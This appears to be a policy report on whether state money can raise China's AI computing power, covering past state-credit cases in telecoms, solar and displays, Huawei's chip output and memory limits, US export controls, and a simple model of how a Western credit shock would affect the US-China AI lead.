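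The 2009 programme suggests a risk in the draft plan to spend 2 trillion yuan on a national network of data centres. If local banks had to buy much of the debt, the telecoms companies would get their data centres, but smaller private developers would find it harder to borrow. Tencent and Alibaba would probably be little affected, since the largest companies in Huang and colleagues' data showed no significant loss. In Cong and colleagues' data, companies also got 95% of their new loans from banks that already lent to them, and a start-up funded by share sales has no existing lender.

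### Telecoms equipment after 2001

The telecoms equipment industry of the late 1990s is the case closest to today's AI boom, because suppliers lent customers the money to buy their equipment. Lenders included Lucent in the United States, Nortel in Canada and Ericsson in Sweden. When the telecoms bubble burst, many young network operators failed and the suppliers took the losses. Ericsson's provisions for such loans reached 7.9 billion kronor ($1.3 billion) by the third quarter of 2002, according to a Bloomberg report carried by China Daily (2011).

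Huawei, a private Chinese company, was also short of money in 2001 and sold its power-supply business to the American company Emerson for $750 million. Huawei got its first large credit line from China Development Bank three years after the crash. ZTE, a smaller Chinese rival, received similar help.

| Date | Supplier | Lender | Credit line |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2004 | Huawei | China Development Bank | $10 billion |
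| March 2009 | ZTE | China Development Bank | $15 billion |
| 2009 | ZTE | Export-Import Bank of China | €6.7 billion |
| September 2009 | Huawei | China Development Bank | $30 billion |
| December 2012 | ZTE | China Development Bank | $20 billion |

These trade-press figures come from Light Reading's *Line of credit matches its expected annual contract sales* (2009), Fierce Network and eWeek's *China's $20 Billion Loan to ZTE to Change Telecom Industry* (2012). The later Huawei and ZTE credit lines replaced or extended earlier ones, so the rows cannot be added together. Most of the money was for customers. A network operator in Brazil or Mexico, for example, borrowed from the Chinese bank to buy Chinese equipment. If the operator failed, the bank took the loss, whereas a failed customer in 2001 had damaged Lucent or Ericsson directly. Swedish and US export-credit agencies generally made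 much smaller loans, according to Fierce Network.

According to China Daily, the Brazilian company Tele Norte Leste borrowed for seven years at about 4%, with no payments for the first two, when Brazilian companies were paying an average of 5.99% on dollar debt. If it repaid the loan in equal parts over the last five years, the lower rate was equivalent to a discount of about 8% on the equipment. Huawei and ZTE also offered discounts of up to 50%, according to *Up, up and Huawei*, so their low prices probably won more orders than the cheap credit.

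Credit mattered more in 2009, when customers had trouble borrowing elsewhere. Mexico's América Móvil was looking for $1 billion to upgrade its network that year, and its finance chief recalled that even strong companies were paying very high rates. Huawei's offer came with good financing.

By 2010, about nine years after the crash, Huawei had 15.7% of the $78.6 billion world market for network equipment, second to Ericsson's 19.6%. It later overtook Ericsson. By 2010 Huawei's rivals had shrunk or disappeared. Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, the same year Nokia and Siemens combined their network businesses, and Nortel went bankrupt in January 2009.

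How much of this was due to state credit is disputed. Fred Hochberg, then head of the US Export-Import Bank, named the $30 billion credit line as one reason for Huawei's dramatic growth, CIOL reports. Huawei replied that the money was for its customers and that such financing was standard practice. By February 2011 China Development Bank had lent those customers $10 billion, a third of the credit line. Even if it lent all of this in 2009 and 2010, it averaged $5 billion a year, about a sixth of the $30 billion of contracts Huawei expected to sign in 2009.

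Direct grants were smaller still, at $1.6 billion from 2008 to 2018, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation summarised by IEEE ComSoc (2019), an engineers' association. In the last five of those years, Huawei's grants were 17 times Nokia's. Protected demand at home was probably worth more. China planned to spend $59 billion on 3G networks between 2009 and 2011, and Huawei and ZTE were winning most of the contracts. Nortel had also damaged itself with an accounting scandal.

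ZTE's experience shows that credit can increase a company's market share without making it healthy. ZTE used a 2009 credit line to win customers during the downturn, but by 2012 it had weak sales, falling profits and layoffs, according to TelecomLead's *ZTE’s $20 billion deal with CDB gives financial boost*, and the state-owned China Development Bank (CDB) responded by lending it more.

### Solar panels after 2008

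Chinese companies made fewer than one in ten of the world's solar cells in 2005 and about half of its panels by 2010. Western investors paid for much of the early growth. Suntech, a manufacturer in Wuxi, listed in New York in 2005, and several competitors followed. Most of the panels went to Europe, where governments guaranteed a high price for solar electricity.

The financial crisis hurt both sources of money, and state lenders stepped in. In 2010 China Development Bank promised China's largest solar manufacturers more than $30 billion of credit. As with Huawei, they drew only part of it. Their new factories produced far more panels than the world was buying, and the price fell from about $4 per watt of capacity in 2008 to below $1 in 2012.

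Rival solar manufacturers failed when they had no lender willing to wait for repayment. Solyndra, a Californian manufacturer, went bankrupt in September 2011 despite a $535 million loan guaranteed by the US government. Q-Cells of Germany, the world's largest cell maker in 2008, became insolvent in April 2012. By 2021 China made about three-quarters of the world's solar panels and an even larger share of their cells.

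Some Chinese companies failed too. Suntech, once the world's largest solar panel maker, defaulted on $541 million of bonds in March 2013, and its main Chinese subsidiary entered bankruptcy days later. A Chinese competitor, Shunfeng, bought the subsidiary for 3 billion yuan and kept its factories running. Foreign bondholders lost most of their money, but the factories and trained workers stayed in China. Bankruptcy counts therefore overstate the failure of state-backed investment as industrial policy, though they don't overstate the harm to investors.

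### Display panels and memory chips

BOE, a state-backed company in Beijing, entered the flat-screen market in 2003 by buying the liquid-crystal display (LCD) business of South Korea's Hydis for $380 million. It lost money for years. In 2008, during the financial crisis, the city of Hefei agreed to fund much of a 17.5 billion yuan BOE factory, which opened in 2010. Other cities made similar deals. By about 2018 BOE was shipping more large LCD panels than any other company, and in 2022 Samsung stopped making them.

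Samsung stopped making LCD panels because Chinese overcapacity had made them unprofitable, not because it had run out of money. It concentrated on OLED, a newer and better kind of display where it was ahead, and South Korea kept its lead in OLED for some time. China took 19 years to win the LCD market, from BOE's purchase of Hydis to Samsung's exit.

Samsung had used the same method in memory chips. It kept building factories during a slump in the mid-1980s, covered part of its heavy losses with money from its other businesses, and by the early 1990s was the largest maker of DRAM, the working memory in computers. Counter-cyclical investment (continuing to build while competitors cut back) requires an owner, whether government or private, who will accept years of losses.

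Chinese memory makers have progressed more slowly than BOE. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which Hefei also backed, began producing DRAM in 2019 and had only about a twentieth of world sales five years later. During the memory slump of 2022 and 2023, SK Hynix of South Korea said it would cut its investment by more than half, while YMTC received about 49 billion yuan of new capital, mostly from state investors. But Washington had restricted American exports to YMTC in December 2022, so the company could not freely spend the money on the best equipment.

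### Ventures that never caught up

Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC) is the best-known failure. Its founders started it in 2017 with little of their own money and announced a 128 billion yuan plan to make advanced processors. A district government in Wuhan backed it, and a former executive of TSMC, the world's leading chip manufacturer, ran it. The project had taken in about 15 billion yuan by the end of 2019. Work stopped in 2020, and the company closed in 2021 without producing a chip commercially.

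Tsinghua Unigroup failed on a larger scale. The company, controlled by Tsinghua University, borrowed heavily to buy chip businesses and in 2015 proposed buying the American memory maker Micron for $23 billion. In November 2020 it defaulted on a 1.3 billion yuan bond while owing about 200 billion yuan in total. A state-backed group of investors took it over in 2022. YMTC, which Unigroup had controlled, kept making chips, as Suntech's factories had kept making panels.

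Neither company failed because of a recession. Officials had funded HSMC before checking whether its founders could pay their share, and lenders had treated Unigroup's university owner as a guarantee, which fits Cong and colleagues' explanation of what went wrong in 2009.

A third company, Fujian Jinhua, had both money and a nearly finished memory factory. In October 2018 the United States cut it off from American equipment after accusing it of using technology stolen from Micron. Its suppliers' engineers left, and state credit could not have replaced them quickly. Its production plans stalled within months.

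### What frontier AI has in common with these industries

Solar cells and LCD screens were decades old when Chinese companies began making them on a huge scale, and the technology was changing slowly enough for a late entrant to catch up. Frontier AI is changing much faster. But published research, open-weight models and distillation spread knowledge quickly, which helps Chinese developers reach a level that Americans have already reached. The leader may then respond as it did in the display industry, by giving up the cheaper product and staying ahead in the better one.

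Chinese companies could also buy the equipment they needed. Solar companies bought production lines from German, Swiss and American suppliers, and BOE bought an existing business along with its patents and engineers. Chinese AI developers need chips that Washington restricts, so their position is closer to that of Fujian Jinhua or YMTC than to that of Suntech.

AI most resembles the earlier industries in price competition. Many customers want a model that is good enough and cheap, just as network operators accepted Huawei's equipment at a large discount. State money could therefore help Chinese companies win users in developing countries, as Chatham House expects. It would do less to produce the most capable model, because selling below cost takes money and computing power that a developer could have used for research.

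AI chips lose their value within a few years, whereas a solar or display factory that opened in 2010 could still be useful a decade later, even after its first owner had gone bankrupt. Extra investment in chips during a slump would therefore give China an advantage for only a few years, and China would have to use that time to develop better models or build better chip factories.

The financial strength of the rivals matters most. Nortel and Q-Cells each depended on one industry and had no wealthy parent company. CoreWeave and OpenAI are in a similar position. Alphabet and Microsoft, like Samsung in the 1980s, have other businesses to support them through a slump and could take over what weaker companies abandoned. When Nortel collapsed, many of its assets went to Ericsson, and export controls would make it even harder for a Chinese company to buy a bankrupt American company's chips.

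## Whether Chinese money can be turned into chips

Unlike the solar and display makers, AI companies in China face American export controls at several stages of turning money into a working data centre. Over the next two years, those controls and the time needed to build memory factories will probably limit Chinese computing power more than any shortage of funds.

### From money to a working data centre

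A Chinese company can get AI computing power by buying Chinese chips, importing foreign ones or renting machines abroad. To make a Chinese chip, a factory prints a design onto silicon wafers and cuts them into logic dies, the pieces that do the arithmetic. The dies need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data about as fast as the dies can process it. A packaging company mounts the dies and memory together, and the finished chips go into servers. The servers need electricity, and software has to divide the work among thousands of chips.

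| Step | Main Chinese companies | Main obstacle | Would more money help by the end of 2028? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head | Long development times | A little |
| Advanced wafers | SMIC | No access to the best lithography machines | Yes for quantity, no for quality |
| HBM | CXMT, XMC | Late start, low yields, import ban | Slowly |
| Packaging | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian | Failures in large packages | Yes |
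| Power and buildings | Telecoms and cloud companies | Sites far from customers | Yes |
| Software | Huawei, model developers | Immature tools | Yes |

The last column is a judgement based mostly on a September study of Huawei by Epoch AI. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half as many as the process Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips. China cannot buy the machines that would close this gap, and Epoch doesn't expect Chinese versions until after 2030.

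Huawei could make up for sparse transistors with bigger dies, but a bigger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall randomly on the wafer, the share of good dies is

Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area. Epoch uses the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres with a 70% yield. At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. For its current AI chip, the Ascend 950, Huawei cut each die from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, which in this example would double the yield from 18% to 35%.

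### Huawei's output and the memory shortage

Analysts add up different chips by comparing their peak speed with that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will ship the equivalent of 23 million, so Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, also estimated 4%, using assumptions it called very aggressive.

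| Huawei chip, 2026 | Units | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that China can make | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

The units are Epoch's estimates, and the last column is calculated from the chips' speeds. Foreign HBM goes into more than 40% of this year's output. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks before an American ban took effect, and Epoch expects that stockpile to run out this year. From 2027 Huawei will have to rely on smugglers and two Chinese memory makers that have only just begun making HBM.

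The Chinese memory maker CXMT is making HBM3, a type that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022. Only about a fifth of what it makes is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. In Epoch's model, CXMT starts 30,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month at the end of 2028, and it takes five months to turn a wafer into finished chips. Even with that growth, Huawei would make just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it used only Chinese HBM, about 1% of Nvidia's output.

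Logic dies are easier to get than memory. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, while Huawei needed at most 20,000. Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, cites a much lower figure from Nikkei Asia: under 20,000 wafers a month now, with a goal of 100,000 within two years. The two may define "advanced" differently. If Nikkei is right, wafers could run short soon after the memory shortage ends.

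Huawei's chips also perform worse in practice than their peak speed suggests. Even with help from Huawei's engineers, DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run on Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia. Software probably offers the best return on extra money, because no export control stops Chinese engineers from improving it. SemiAnalysis found that the same Nvidia machine produced almost five times as much text with one program as with another. If better software raised the useful output of Huawei's 2026 chips by half, China would gain the equivalent of 440,000 H100s without making more chips. DeepSeek released tools in the autumn to help other developers use Ascend chips, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*.

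### Nvidia chips that arrive, wait or stay abroad

In January 2026 Washington began considering sales of Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind the best. The conditions included a cap at half the number sold to American customers and a 25% tariff on chips passing through the United States. In July the Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that these were to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them.

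Beijing now blocks more of these chips than Washington does, because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. In November two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong warehouses, waiting for permission to enter the mainland. An H200 counts as roughly one H100, so the stockpile would equal two-thirds of Huawei's yearly output, measured in H100s.

The stockpile figure of 600,000 chips looks too high. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), and very few in the quarter before. If those sales covered 600,000 chips, each would have sold for $4,000, far below any plausible price. Either the stockpile is much smaller or many of the chips came through other sellers. Several large internet companies have each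 received about 10,000 chips.

Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said in November that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips to China. She later told CNBC that Nvidia no longer ships the H200 anywhere, according to Minval Politika's *Nvidia больше не поставляет в Китай ИИ-чипы H200*. A new political deal would therefore probably have to cover a different chip.

Demand has already pushed up the price of these chips. In late October sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to The AZB's *600,000 Nvidia H200 Chips Await Shipment to China Amid Beijing’s Import Curbs*. A billion yuan now buys about 1,300 of the chips, down from about 4,000 in 2025.

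Chinese companies also rent Nvidia's best chips in foreign data centres, mostly in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that these rentals provide about a fifth of China's AI compute, but a third of the compute good enough to train the most advanced models, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. On 16 November the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule under which suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than about 750 H100s' worth of computing. Operators already serving Chinese customers must get permission by 17 February 2027, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*.

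The rule exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and ChinaTalk notes that it doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States. Officials also decide licences case by case with no stated criteria, so the outcomes depend heavily on who is deciding.

### China's total against America's

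ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April, counts chips from every source and estimates China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a likely range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Rented machines make up about 1 million, Chinese chips 900,000, legal imports 460,000 and smuggled chips 450,000. A separate estimate, based on what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, was nearly the same. Smuggling is the hardest part to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the smuggled total through 2025 at 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

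The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, has a newer and higher estimate of 4.6 million H100-equivalents in China now and 8.8 million by the end of 2027, about 65% of them American-designed, the Russian technology site ServerNews reports. The institute also estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training. *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* (Guo and Xu, 2026) gives America 75% of the world's compute and China 15%, a ratio of five to one. Ten to one remains a fair middle figure, and the ratio will probably rise, since Nvidia's shipments in 2026 alone are five times China's whole stock.

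The 2027 forecast predates the November rule and assumes that rented capacity grows from 1 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. If strict enforcement ended all rentals, China would have 6 million at the end of 2027, almost a third less than forecast.

### What the exaflop totals leave out

China's industry ministry counted 2,185 exaflops of AI computing power in June 2026, 177% more than a year earlier. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. The ministry's target for 2030 is 9,800 exaflops, and it expects 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in data centres, networks and other information infrastructure between 2026 and 2030.

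These totals are hard to convert into chips. An H100 performs 989 trillion calculations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with less precise 8-bit ones, so June's total equals about 2.2 million H100s if it counts 16-bit calculations, or 1.1 million if it counts 8-bit ones. A national total also adds together chips that could never work on the same model, because they are in different cities or too slow, and it doesn't show how many are switched on. It leaves out the machines that Chinese companies rent abroad, which are among the best they use.

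Chinese agencies may not count the same things. The planning agency reported 2,450 exaflops for July, according to ServerNews, 265 more than the industry ministry reported for June. A government speech that a ChinaTalk reader pointed out gave 1,590 for the end of 2025, so growth in the first half of the year averaged only about 100 a month. A difference in definitions seems likelier than a sudden jump in July.

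The 2030 target of 9,800 exaflops is fairly modest. Reaching it from June's total takes growth of about 40% a year, far below the latest rate of 177%. At 16-bit precision, the target equals the computing power of 9.9 million H100s, less than half of what Nvidia will ship in 2026.

James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, warns that limited Chinese chip production could delay the planned national network of data centres beyond its 2028 completion date. At least 80% of the network's core technology has to be Chinese, so most of its chip money would go towards Huawei chips, which other companies are already queuing for.

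### Idle data centres during a shortage

China is short of good chips but has too many data centres in the wrong places. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* reports that some centres were using only about 20% of their capacity and that, according to local media, up to 80% of newly built capacity was idle. It also reports that the monthly rent for an H100 server had fallen from 180,000 yuan to 75,000. Introl sells data-centre services and is describing the aftermath of a building rush in 2023 and 2024, so its account is poor evidence about use today. However, ServerNews found in September 2026 that a state programme to move computing to western China, where land and power are cheap, still had idle centres and struggled to sell their capacity.

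Chinese companies with popular models have run short of computing capacity. Moonshot temporarily stopped taking new subscribers after releasing K3 because its servers were nearly full, according to Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. A half-empty data centre in the west may be no use to Moonshot if its chips are too old or its software doesn't suit the model. Local officials prefer projects that open quickly, so a burst of state money could well produce more data centres with these problems. Linking the existing centres, as the national plan proposes, would cost less than building new ones and might bring some of them into use.

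### What an extra yuan would buy by the end of 2028

If the state spent an extra 400 billion yuan a year on AI data centres in 2027 and 2028, about the yearly cost of the national plan, and put half of it into chips, it would spend about an extra $59 billion on chips over the two years. Huawei expects to earn about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware (2026), or roughly $13,600 for each H100-equivalent it makes. At that price, $59 billion would buy about 4.3 million H100-equivalents.

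Huawei couldn't make nearly that many. Chinese HBM will support fewer than a million chips a year even in 2028, and existing customers want all of them. Huawei could more easily make extra 950PR chips, which use slower memory. Doubling this year's 750,000 would add about 760,000 H100-equivalents over two years. If a third of the dies worked, the extra chips would need about 2,500 wafers a month, which SMIC could probably spare even on Nikkei's low count.

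On these assumptions, each extra yuan meant for chips would buy less than 0.2 yuan of additional computing power at today's prices. The rest would push prices up, buy chips that would otherwise go to other Chinese buyers, or go unspent. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and Huawei's current plans include no other chips with slower memory after the 950PR. Those chips are also best at processing users' prompts, which needs less data from memory than generating answers does. They would help train frontier models mainly by freeing up better chips.

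Nvidia's workstation cards are the main exception. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, which American rules allow. At list price the cards are together worth over $35 billion, equal to a quarter of this year's forecast Chinese spending on AI infrastructure. Kress says Nvidia still sells to China for gaming, cars and workstations. As long as both governments permit these sales, extra yuan can buy a lot of weaker foreign hardware, mostly useful for running models.

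Money spent on memory factories now would yield more chips later. In Epoch's optimistic scenario for 2030, 18 times as many wafers go into HBM as at the end of 2026, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. That would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

### How a Western slump would change the supply

A credit shock deep enough to cancel American data centres would free a lot of chipmaking capacity. Epoch AI found that four American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging by value in 2025. China couldn't legally buy the spare HBM, but smuggling it would become cheaper. Epoch calculates that smuggling ten times Huawei's domestic HBM supply in 2028 would cost over $40 billion and raise Huawei's output to about 11 million H100-equivalents, 11% of Nvidia's. It considers smuggling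 on that scale implausible. Even at half the price, the HBM would cost more than all of Huawei's AI chip revenue this year, so the plan wouldn't be much more plausible.

The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the rule on foreign data centres could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion of revenue next year. But Kress said the rule would have no effect on total revenue because other customers were waiting. In a slump, those customers would disappear and Nvidia would bear the full loss.

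Cheap rental capacity would help China more than unsold chips would, because rented machines need no import permit from Beijing. A data-centre owner in Malaysia who had lost Western tenants would have good reason to look for Chinese ones. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that, before the rules came out, Nvidia had told operators that at least 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies. Falling Western demand would make that share harder to reach. A consultant told Hindustan Times that middlemen might also rent machines in Japan or Kazakhstan on behalf of Chinese customers.

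Chip companies would also lobby harder to sell to China, and lobbying has worked before. Washington loosened its H200 policy after months of pressure from Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, even though Nvidia was selling everything it could make. He argued that keeping American companies out would help their Chinese competitors. The Institute for Progress replies that Huawei can't meet Chinese demand, so American chips would add to China's computing power instead of replacing Chinese chips. This argument is convincing while memory is scarce, but it will weaken if Chinese supply catches up with demand. Huang resigned in November, and ChinaTalk reports that President Trump has since pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate him.

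There is also evidence that Washington would tighten controls. It issued the November rule during the sell-off, although a scandal over diverted chips prompted it, not falling share prices or a shrinking lead. Senators have proposed tracking chips, letting Congress review export licences and making the Netherlands and Japan match American limits on chipmaking equipment, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. These proposals would gain support if China's models caught up during a slump. But Trump has suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed earlier restrictions to protect relations with Beijing. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, considers a middle path between a deal with China and strict enforcement the most likely outcome.

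A slump would also hurt the suppliers both countries rely on. Epoch AI found that memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on components for American AI chips in two years, so SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron would lose heavily if orders fell. They plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on new factories by 2030, and cancelling some of them would leave Nvidia short of memory in the recovery. China would lose less, because it can't legally buy their high-bandwidth memory. It might also get better access to equipment. Besi, a Dutch maker of chip-stacking machines, already earned 45% of its sales in China at the end of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. Toolmakers that lost Western orders would depend more on China, and their governments would be less willing to restrict those sales. However, the Chinese memory maker CXMT also sells ordinary memory, so a fall in world prices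 would reduce its income as it tried to expand.

The net effect depends on how deep the slump is. In a mild slump, American buyers would still take every good chip, so strict controls would lose the US little revenue and China's access would probably get worse. In a deep one, spare capacity and lost revenue would create pressure for looser enforcement, and China would probably gain, mainly by renting chips. Trade policy therefore matters more than state funding over this period, because it affects China's access to the roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents that the Institute for Progress expected it to rent by the end of 2027, more than three times as many as an extra $59 billion of chip funding would add on the assumptions above.

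### When money would become the tighter limit

For now, the largest buyers complain about a shortage of chips. Alibaba's chief executive expects its shortage of computing power to worsen over the next two years, and Huawei's chairman said in the autumn that the company could not meet demand even within China. Guo and Xu blame a lack of funding as well as export controls, but their evidence is about China's weak consumer demand and heavy debts, and doesn't show that chips are going unsold.

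A successful expansion of memory production could change this around the end of the decade. Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which would cost $163 billion to $245 billion at today's prices. Chinese companies are forecast to spend about $193 billion on all AI infrastructure in 2027. Even if the price of chips halved, Huawei's alone would take up roughly half of a budget that size, which also has to cover buildings, power and networks.

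Money could become the limiting factor much sooner if Washington and Beijing both allowed sales of better Nvidia chips, since companies that have committed $35 billion to weaker chips would want the better ones too. A collapse in the platforms' consumer profits would have the same effect. Smaller developers have to keep releasing new models to raise money, according to Hindustan Times, so a lack of chips can also leave them short of funds.

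The clearest sign of the change would be Huawei chips without buyers, or falling prices for H200 servers while import rules stayed the same.

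## How much of the lead a shock would remove

Extra Chinese money will buy few extra chips over the next two years, so a Western credit shock would shrink the American lead mainly by slowing American progress. The effect depends on how far American developers slow down, how much Chinese developers rely on following them, and how much damage the shock does inside China. If American progress ran 30% slower for a year, a six-month lead would shrink by 10% to 60% on the assumptions below.

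### A simple model

The model here is an original illustration with round numbers, not a forecast from published research. It measures capability in months of American progress at the pace before the shock. After T months of slower American progress:

q = 1 − d(1 − s) − h

capability distance = L − (q − s)T

- L is the distance when American progress starts to slow.
- s is the new American pace as a fraction of the old one.
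- q is the Chinese pace on the same scale.
- d is the share of Chinese progress that depends on following American models.
- h is the share of its pace that China loses directly, for example because start-ups can't sell shares.

If s is 0.7, American developers need a month to make the progress they used to make in three weeks. If half of Chinese progress depends on following them, China slows by half of the American 30%, to a pace of 0.85. If the shock also directly reduces China's pace by a further 0.1, it falls to 0.75. The table starts from a lead of six months.

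| Assumption about China | Chinese pace (q) | Distance after 12 months | Months until the gap closes | Calendar lag after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (d = 0, h = 0) | 1.00 | 2.4 | 20 | 3.4 |
| Half dependent (d = 0.5, h = 0) | 0.85 | 4.2 | 40 | 6.0 |
| Half dependent and directly hit (d = 0.5, h = 0.1) | 0.75 | 5.4 | 120 | 7.7 |

The American lead shrinks each month by (1 − d)(1 − s) − h, where h is the direct damage to China's progress. If d is 0.5 and s is 0.7, the lead stops shrinking when h reaches 0.15 and grows if h is any higher. If American progress didn't slow at all, an h of 0.1 would lengthen the lead from 6 months to 7.2 months over a year.

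The starting lag affects how long China would take to catch up but not how much it would gain in a year. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the frontier by about eight months. With an eight-month lag, a half-dependent China would need 53 months to catch up instead of 40, but it would still gain 1.8 months in the first year.

Nobody has measured h. The autumn sell-off barely affected Tencent's access to money but badly hurt Zhipu's, so h is probably small for the platforms and larger for the start-ups. h could even be negative in a deep slump that made foreign data centres cheaper to rent.

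The model also assumes that the two countries were advancing at the same speed before the shock, which is true only on average. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, but the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. Ordinary swings of that size could easily hide a change of one or two months.

### Why the calendar lag can rise while the lead shrinks

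When American progress starts to slow, the best Chinese models match American models from six months earlier. Over the following months, Chinese developers repeat progress that America made at its old speed before the shock. The slowdown can't change when those American models came out, so it can't shorten the calendar lag yet. If China keeps its old pace, the lag stays at six months. If China slows to a fraction q of its old pace, the lag grows to L + (1 − q)T after T months, where L is the initial six-month lag.

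China reaches the level that America had at the start of the slowdown after L/q months. That takes six months if China is independent, about seven if it is half dependent, and eight if it is also directly hit. From then on Chinese developers retrace the slower progress that America made during the shock, and the lag is:

calendar lag = T(1 − q/s) + L/s

For a half-dependent China, the lag rises from 6 months to 7.1 and is back at 6.0 after a year. Comparing release dates would then show no change, although the capability gap would have shrunk by 30%. If the shock also hit China directly, the lag would be 7.7 months after a year. That would look like a growing American lead, even though the capability gap would have narrowed slightly.

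Once China has passed the old American level, the capability gap equals s times the calendar lag, so at s = 0.7 each month of lag represents only 0.7 months of progress at the old pace.

Measuring the lead in months and in capability points can also give different results without a shock. Since January, open-weight models have trailed closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's capability index. The best models have gained about 15 points a year since April 2024, and at that pace 8 points is more than six months of progress. The gap in months was smaller because closed models had improved unusually fast just beforehand.

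### How American progress responds to compute

The most useful published work on s is *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025). It uses a measure from the research organisation METR called the time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

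In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that rate. Halving compute growth therefore halves progress, so s is 0.5. When they also included researchers' labour and assumed that staff numbers kept rising, halving compute growth cut progress by about 45%, so s was 0.55.

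Compute grows exponentially, so s is the logarithm of the yearly growth multiple after the shock divided by the logarithm of the multiple before it. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year. If a laboratory's compute had been quadrupling each year and then grew only 2.6-fold, s would be 0.7. If it only doubled, s would be 0.5.

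An s of 0.7 is a mild slowdown. Suppose a laboratory's compute rose from 1 unit to 4 in the year before the shock. It would need 16 units a year later to stay on trend. If its spending were frozen and it could afford only the same 3 extra units again, it would have 7, a rise of 75%, and s would be about 0.4. The laboratory could limit the slowdown by moving chips from customers to research or by buying newer chips that do more per dollar. If s fell to 0.4, America's lead over a half-dependent China would shrink from 6 months to 2.4 in a year.

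The evidence that time horizon grows with training compute is decent but narrow. Whitfill and colleagues tested the relationship on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms but used different amounts of compute. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation across 30 data points, or 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently each model used its training compute. That slope implies that ten times as much training compute gives a time horizon nearly three times as long. The gains seemed to level off at the highest levels of compute. If returns do diminish, their forecast is that a slowdown in compute would delay AI that can handle week-long tasks by seven years instead of two.

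That forecast used OpenAI's 2025 spending plans, under which compute growth was due to slow from about 2028. So some of the slowdown that people would blame on a credit shock might have come anyway.

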